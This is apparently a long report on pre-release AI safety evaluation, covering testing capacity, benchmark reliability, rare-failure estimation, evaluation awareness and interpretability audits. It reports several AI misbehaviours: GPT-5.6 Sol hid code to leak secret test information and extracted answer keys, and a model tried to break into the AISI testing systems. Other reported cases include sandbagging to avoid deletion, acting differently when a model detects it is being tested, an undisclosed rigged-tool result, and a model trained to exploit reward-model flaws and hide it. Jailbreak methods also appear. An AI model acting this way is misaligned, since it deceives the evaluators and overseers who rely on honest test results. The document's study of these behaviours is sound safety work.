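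Suppose an evaluation team needs three weeks for each model and can handle two at once. It can test about 35 models a year. If a new model arrives every week, about 17 of the year's 52 models will still be waiting when it ends, and the next one would wait six months for its test to begin. Since developers are unlikely to hold a model back that long, the team would have to skip a third of the models or cut each test to two weeks.

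Automation could clear the backlog even if it sped up only part of the work. If software did half of the work ten times as fast, each test would take 1.65 weeks and the team would finish about 1.2 models a week. The team would keep up with new releases, but it would need more than a year and a half to clear the 17 models left over from the first year.

Triage, which means saving the longest tests for the models that need them most, can help even more. If one model in four gets the full three weeks and the rest get one week each, the average test takes a week and a half. The team can then finish four models every three weeks, which is enough to keep up with one release a week. If developers release two a week, the backlog returns and grows by about 35 models a year.

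Charnock and colleagues make a similar proposal about evaluators' access to models. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, but evaluators should get more when a model's abilities have jumped. It is hard to know beforehand which updates are minor. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, but it relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how the model was trained, which METR did not independently verify. An update that barely changes a model's hacking ability can also have a major effect in a talking toy bear, if it makes the model more likely to keep a child chatting.

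### Signs that testing has improved

External testing is far more common than it was in 2023. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation report from 2023, three from 2024 and nine from 2025, including three on Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. It lists only two from 2026, but METR also carried out two broader risk assessments that year, each lasting up to three months. METR has now worked with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

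Some tests last much longer than those in the table. The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about three months before the release of GPT-5, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The two sides met roughly weekly. The institute looked for weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and the institute tested again. Such an arrangement may be more useful than a single long test, because evaluators can apply what they learn about a company's safeguards to its next model.

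Developers also run far more automated tests than people could run by hand. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. This figure reflects the scale of the testing but doesn't show how much the testing found.

The best evidence of progress is that safeguards have become harder to break. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This was about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection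 varied between companies.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95% instead of 99%. OpenAI's own figures show a much larger gap. On one set of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97% of the requests and Sol only 6%. That gap overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that beat its earlier models.

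Stronger safeguards take longer to test. A red-teamer who needs ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak could find one, wait for a fix and try again many times in a week. If each search takes seven hours, a normal working week has time for about five. A three-day test therefore allows fewer searches than it did when safeguards were weak, even though the model is safer.

It is less clear whether safeguards improve as models become more capable. An exploratory comparison of ten models, four closed and six open-weight, found no clear link between a model's capability and how well it withstood 100 attempts to break its safeguards. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and the result is compatible with a fairly strong link in either direction. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 (where 1 is a perfect match) for researchers to be 95% confident that it isn't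 zero. The models also had very similar capability scores, from 0.86 to 0.92, and the researchers had to estimate 13 of the 70 figures behind the comparison.

### Dates that would settle the question

Anyone could check whether external tests finish in time if developers and evaluators published a few dates for each model:

- when each evaluator got access, and to which version
- when the developer stopped changing the model and its safeguards
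- when each evaluator finished and delivered its results
- when the developer decided to release the model
- when the first customers and then the public could use it

The length of the test is the time between the first and third dates. If an evaluator finished before the developer stopped making changes, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5, someone still needs to test the final version. If the results arrived after the decision to release, they could not have influenced it.

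Developers would also have to list the models that no outsider tested. Otherwise the published dates would cover only the tested models, and the average would look better than it is. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already contains most of the evaluator's dates, so keeping such records is practical. A year of similar logs from every evaluator, compared with a full list of releases, would show what share of models went on sale before their tests were finished.

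## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Even when a developer finishes its tests on time, it has to use a few thousand prompts, mostly written by people looking for faults, to represent the billions that users will send. How well those prompts represent real use depends on how the testers build the evaluation.

### How an evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot gives safe advice about painkillers. It would go through five steps:

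1. It states a claim, such as "When adults ask how much paracetamol to take, the chatbot never recommends more than the packet allows."
2. It writes or collects tasks that could prove the claim wrong, perhaps 1,000 questions about doses.
3. It scores the answers. A pharmacist, a simple program or another model marks each one as safe or unsafe.
4. It makes a comparison, for instance by putting the same questions to its previous model. Without one, it is hard to judge whether three unsafe answers in 1,000 is a good result.
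5. It draws an inference about the answers that users will get after release.

The score comes from the first four steps, but users depend on the inference, which can be wrong even when every mark is correct.

Bengio and colleagues describe three limitations of current tests, one of which is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model find the right answer through shortcuts. A chatbot that picks the correct dose from four options may only have ruled out three implausible ones, which it can't do when a user asks about a dose without listing options.

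Good benchmark results also don't reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers retrained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Makers of toys and companion chatbots want their products to sound warm, and may miss such errors if they rely on the developer's scores.

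The remaining limitation, which supporters of gradual release stress, is that testers can't foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In the painkiller test, the developer might never think of a father who wants to crush an adult tablet for his toddler.

### The same questions in another format

A model's safety score can change a great deal even when the questions stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with most of the plan publicly registered before data collection. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises how a product uses its model. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise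 the original answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies and combined their answers.

Across 60,112 scored responses, the step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because splitting a multiple-choice question usually left most copies of the model without the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models in that check recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

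Gringras therefore ran a smaller experiment on format, in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the results on three safety benchmarks and, for contrast, one test of academic knowledge. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | What a good answer does | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
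| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | Gives the correct fact | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scoring changed along with the question format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice test, while another model judged the open-ended answers. The gaps of about 5 to 20 points therefore don't show that models behave better without answer options. Gringras attributes the gaps to the measurement, not to the models' underlying safety.

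The choice of format can still change a practical decision. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, with 57% good answers against 42% for Opus 4.6. On the open-ended questions, Opus 4.6 led with 75% against 60% for GPT-5.2. A company that wanted the less flattering model for its help desk would have chosen differently depending on the format. Scoring rules can also change the results. If Gringras had used a program that detected refusals by keywords, it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

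The format experiment used only 30 questions from TruthfulQA, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. It also didn't cover dangerous abilities such as hacking. But the main study is large and gives good reason to distrust any single safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. A deployer would learn more by testing the model inside its own product, with questions typed the way its customers type them.

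### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring becomes harder still when a model cheats. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours.

Sol often exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task forbade. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count such attempts.

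| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

None of these methods is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer key as programming skill, and it produced a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

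METR therefore did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an evaluation meant to be independent relied partly on the developer's own results.

Sol is not the only model that cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating and treats its counts as minimums, because the monitor may miss some attempts. Undetected cheating would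 make a model look more capable than it is.

### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading models had passed 90% on the MMLU benchmark.

Small differences between high scores can easily be luck. Suppose two models each answer 500 randomly chosen questions, and one scores 95% and the other 97%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the lower-scoring model could be just as good. Gringras's open-ended stereotype questions had the same problem. All five models scored between 97.5% and 100%, and two made no mistakes. The test could not show which of those two was less biased, or whether their next versions had improved.

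Scores can also rise because the answers have leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. The answers had appeared in academic papers, blog posts and pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 instead recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

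Testers can write new questions and keep them private, but a stronger model may soon saturate those too. A saturated test is still worth running as an alarm. If a chatbot that always scored 99% on the painkiller questions suddenly scored 90%, its developer would know something had gone wrong in training.

### What a clean run of tests allows

Even if the tasks and scoring are sound and the chatbot answers all 10,000 test prompts safely, the result only puts an upper limit on its failure rate, as with the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot.

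If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if no test fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people then have 100 million conversations with the chatbot each day, the test result is compatible with as many as 30,000 failures a day.

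The true number could be much lower, or even zero. But the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 47,000 failures a day.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. Red-teamers write prompts that are much nastier than usual, so their failure rate may be higher than the one ordinary users experience. A set of polite, one-line questions may instead give a rate that is too low. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, such as very long ones, and that the model fails in 1% of those. That alone would produce 10,000 failures a day, and the developer could run a million more short questions without seeing any of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests are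 independent. A hundred questions, each reworded a hundred times, give much less information than 10,000 different questions.

Testers often put each question to a model only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

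If a million people each ask a chatbot a similar question once, some of them will get a rare answer that one person might have to ask 10,000 times to see.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Running more than three million conversations per model, as Angell and colleagues did, takes a lot of computing power even for small models. They also tried importance sampling, which needs less. They altered each model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then adjusted the count to estimate the original model's failure rate. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then one half divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000.

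The method could estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, an ordinary test of 500 answers would find no failures about 95% of the time. However, Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the rates of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simply running the model many times, in the setting that allowed the best check. On the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average, which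 is rough but would be enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and many of the events were as simple as whether certain words appeared. Nobody has shown that the method works for an assistant that books flights and deletes files.

Those two methods estimate how often a known prompt leads to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce unwanted behaviour. They first measured this probability for each test prompt, even if the prompt hadn't produced the behaviour yet. On a suitable scale, the highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the risk from untested prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000,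 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts labelled "toxic" and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. One likely cause is that a small test set leaves out some rare kind of prompt, which a line fitted to the common kinds can't predict.

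Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the forecast's straight line would better fit the models' worst failures. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. A developer might hesitate to retrain a commercial model just to make it easier to test, but the lower risk would be another reason to do so.

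Developers also need examples of a rare failure to study what it looks like, and these are hard to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which runs the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those cases. For a one-in-a-billion failure, finding each example this way would take about a billion tries.

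Forecasts like these can help a developer decide where to look for faults before release, but they are not yet good enough to certify that a chatbot with a billion users will fail fewer than ten times a day.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which developers no longer take for granted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in a post written with Apollo Research that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced alignment test results. By December, the company was saying that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

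A model can notice details in a test that would also make a person suspicious, such as a company email system that contains only four messages, one of them a confession of fraud. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning during one test that the scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the American level, which suggests that it comes with general ability rather than from one company's training methods.

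Models don't always mention what they have noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on a model's own remarks would have thought that awareness was falling. (Researchers can also look for unspoken awareness in a model's activations.)

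Recognising a test does no harm if the model still behaves as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, the document that describes how the model should act. Knowing how much awareness changes behaviour is therefore more useful than knowing how common awareness is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting mostly how common it is. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing in the card about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

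One small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

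Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied six models working as agents at OpenAI, on long tasks where the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six handled these situations better in real use than in comparable tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. For example, an agent that thinks it is being tested on persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

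Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose changed the success rate substantially, and stating a false purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, since Fable 5.2 could read in the added line that the benchmark measured behaviour.

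Developers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that models always look better in tests. Overrating a model is the more dangerous error, because it could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. A model could also hide an ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

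### Making tests more like use

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI advises companies to use convincing data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A believable simulated office needs thousands of routine emails as well as the suspicious one, and a better model may detect flaws that the previous one missed.

Developers can test a new model on real past conversations instead of invented scenarios. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that OpenAI tried this in December 2025. The models showed far less awareness of being tested than in ordinary pre-release tests, and OpenAI found a fault in GPT-5.1 caused by a training bug. Such tests are probably the best available guide to everyday use, but they depend on users' permission and can't include situations that no earlier user has been in. For example,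 past conversations won't show how a new model would run a small business by itself if earlier models couldn't.

Developers could also measure and publish the evaluation gap, the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in production. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track this directly. An outside evaluator could do part of this by running each test twice, once with a sentence that reveals its purpose and once without, as peralice did. A large difference between the two results would give readers reason to doubt the score.

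None of this fully deals with a model that has learned to hide its faults. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle whether this has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore also covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of more serious problems.

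### What evaluations do establish

Evaluations are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model builds a working cyberattack in a test, it has that ability, whether it treated the situation as a test or as real use. The result is a lower bound, because the model might do more with better instructions, more time or better tools. Testers only need to check that it did the task itself rather than finding the answer somewhere. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the prompt may have been poor or the model may not have used its full ability.

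Evaluations can also compare two versions of a model. Many faults in a test affect both versions about equally, so the difference between their scores can be informative even if neither score is accurate. If a chatbot's unsafe answers about painkillers fall from 30 in 1,000 to three in 1,000 on the same questions with the same scoring, the new version is very probably better at answering such questions. The comparison is unreliable when a fault affects only one version. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 on the original task, but almost 90% less often when both had read the line about the benchmark.

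Finally, tests find real faults while there is still time to fix them or warn people. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World. Scientists should therefore check the model's results, even if they don't know exactly how often this happens. Some faults are easy to correct. If the painkiller test shows that the chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms when it works out a child's dose, the developer can retrain it and test it again with new questions, in case it has only memorised the old ones. The developer can then use those questions to test every later model before release.

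## What interpretability can show before release

Most safety tests record only what a model writes and does, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it can mislead the testers. Interpretability gives them another source of evidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. People can't read these directly, so researchers have built tools that translate them into scores, labels, words or sentences.

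### Probes

A probe is a small program that checks a model's activations for one known thing. Researchers build it from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest pieces of coding work, and it then scores each new activation. The simplest way to build one is to average the activations for each group of examples and take the difference.

Suppose a toy model computes only two numbers. When the model works honestly, the first averages 1 and the second averages 2. When it cheats, they average 4 and 3. Cheating raises the first number by 3 and the second by 1 on average, so a probe for cheating multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 1, then adds the results.

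| Case | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average honest work | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average cheating | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| New session A | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| New session B | 2 | 1 | 7 |

With a threshold of 10, halfway between the two averages, the probe flags session A and passes session B.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe of this kind, built from simple made-up coding examples. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. To check what the probe detects, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages it scored highest. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another about an image program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the probe responds to something like the general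 idea of gaming a measure.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning missed. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models, depending on the model and benchmark. That range partly reflects a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so an outside replication would be valuable.

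A probe typically errs by responding to the topic instead of the behaviour. A model helping a teacher write a lesson about exam cheating might get a high score while doing nothing wrong. False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model cheats in one session in 1,000, and a probe catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 sessions, the probe would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Probes need so little computing power that a developer can run them on everything, but a slower method has to check what they flag.

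Researchers can also change what a model does by adding such a direction to its activations or subtracting it, which is called steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recounts how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original score had partly measured how well the model detected tests. Steering can have side effects, so researchers also have to check that the model isn't behaving oddly just because its activations were changed.

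### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find things that researchers didn't already know to look for. Researchers train this separate network on a very large number of a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. One activation might be roughly three parts "alcoholic drinks", two parts "sadness" and one part "Russian".

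The output is a list of features with a strength for each. A person or another model has to name every feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and may choose a name that is too broad or wrong. The weighted sum of the features also never matches the original activation exactly, and Nanda's team sees no sign that this error will go away. The missing part could contain something that matters for safety.

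Researchers can also estimate how features influence one another and the final answer. They draw these estimates as an attribution graph, a map of the main steps between a question and a reply.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens translates an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. The older logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then be likely to write. The list can be misleading because the remaining layers would normally transform the activation first.

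The Jacobian lens accounts for those layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose raising one number in an activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "test" by 0.3 and lowers its score for "order" by 0.1. The slopes are 3 and −1, so a value of 0.5 in that position adds 1.5 to the score for "test" and subtracts 0.5 from that for "order". Repeating this calculation for every number and every word produces a ranked list of the words the activation makes more likely.

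The lens turns one activation into a list of words, so an auditor needs no labelled examples. But the slopes it uses are accurate only for small changes, and they differ from one text to another. Single words also lose the connections between ideas. If a model represents the idea that a customer has invented a story, the lens might list "fake", "story" and "customer", and the auditor has to guess how they fit together.

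### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two altered copies of the model they wanted to study. The copy called the verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the copy called the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

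1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token.
2. The verbaliser receives the activation, but not the text, and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

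Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt activation *ĥ*. For a toy activation of (0.6, 0.8) rebuilt as (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers compare the average error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. If guessing gives an average error of 0.32 and the autoencoder averages 0.08, the descriptions account for 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 75% of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 60% and 80%.

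This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore started training both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

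The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymed a line of verse ending in "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the verse with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses made little sense.

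The typical error is a false detail within a roughly correct theme. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Reading the text lets an auditor check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was computing.

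The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, and a coding agent's transcript can be far longer.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. The most useful finding concerned early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention did not seem to be the cause, because the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian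 after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The autoencoder's descriptions gave the researchers only a reason to suspect the training data. They confirmed the suspicion by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" native language from small clues.

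In another test, a tester gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculator, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. A customer would have received the right number but wrongly believed that the calculator had produced it.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less certain than the account of where the number came from, because the graph doesn't test it.

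The audit also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a case where the model neither blackmailed him nor mentioned a test, a description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar signs in 16% of tests of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

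Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure rises and falls when it should. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measured awareness moved in the same direction. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

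These checks support using the measure to compare two tests, but they don't establish 16% or 26% as a true rate. The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen tokens in each reply and counted the reply as aware if the description of any of them mentioned a test. If a suspicion showed up in only 20 of 4,000 tokens, this method would have about a 22% chance of finding it. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the model openly stated it.

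### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model with a known fault. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it claimed that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The Haiku model then learned to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal this.

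The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use tools. To succeed, it had to find the motive behind the odd habits, not just the habits. Without access to the model's training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools, including a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

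This is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If a developer ran ten audits, each with an independent 12% to 15% chance of success, there would be a 72% to 80% chance that at least one succeeded. But audits that use the same tool on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and someone would have to pick out the correct report.

Searching the training documents worked even better. When the auditor had the early documents that described the invented paper, it often found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder's results also depended on which layer it was trained on. One trained on a later layer revealed particular habits but not the motive behind them, and in an audit of a new model, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose.

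### Why two research teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a probe built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because people could understand what it was using. That expectation was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders did similarly poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. Even on the problem of Sonnet 4.5 and its tests, they did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts.

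Nanda's team now thinks it was measuring the wrong thing. Researchers had competed to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how accurate a useful reconstruction had to be. The team now starts from a practical task with a clear result, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers planted, and tries the simplest method first.

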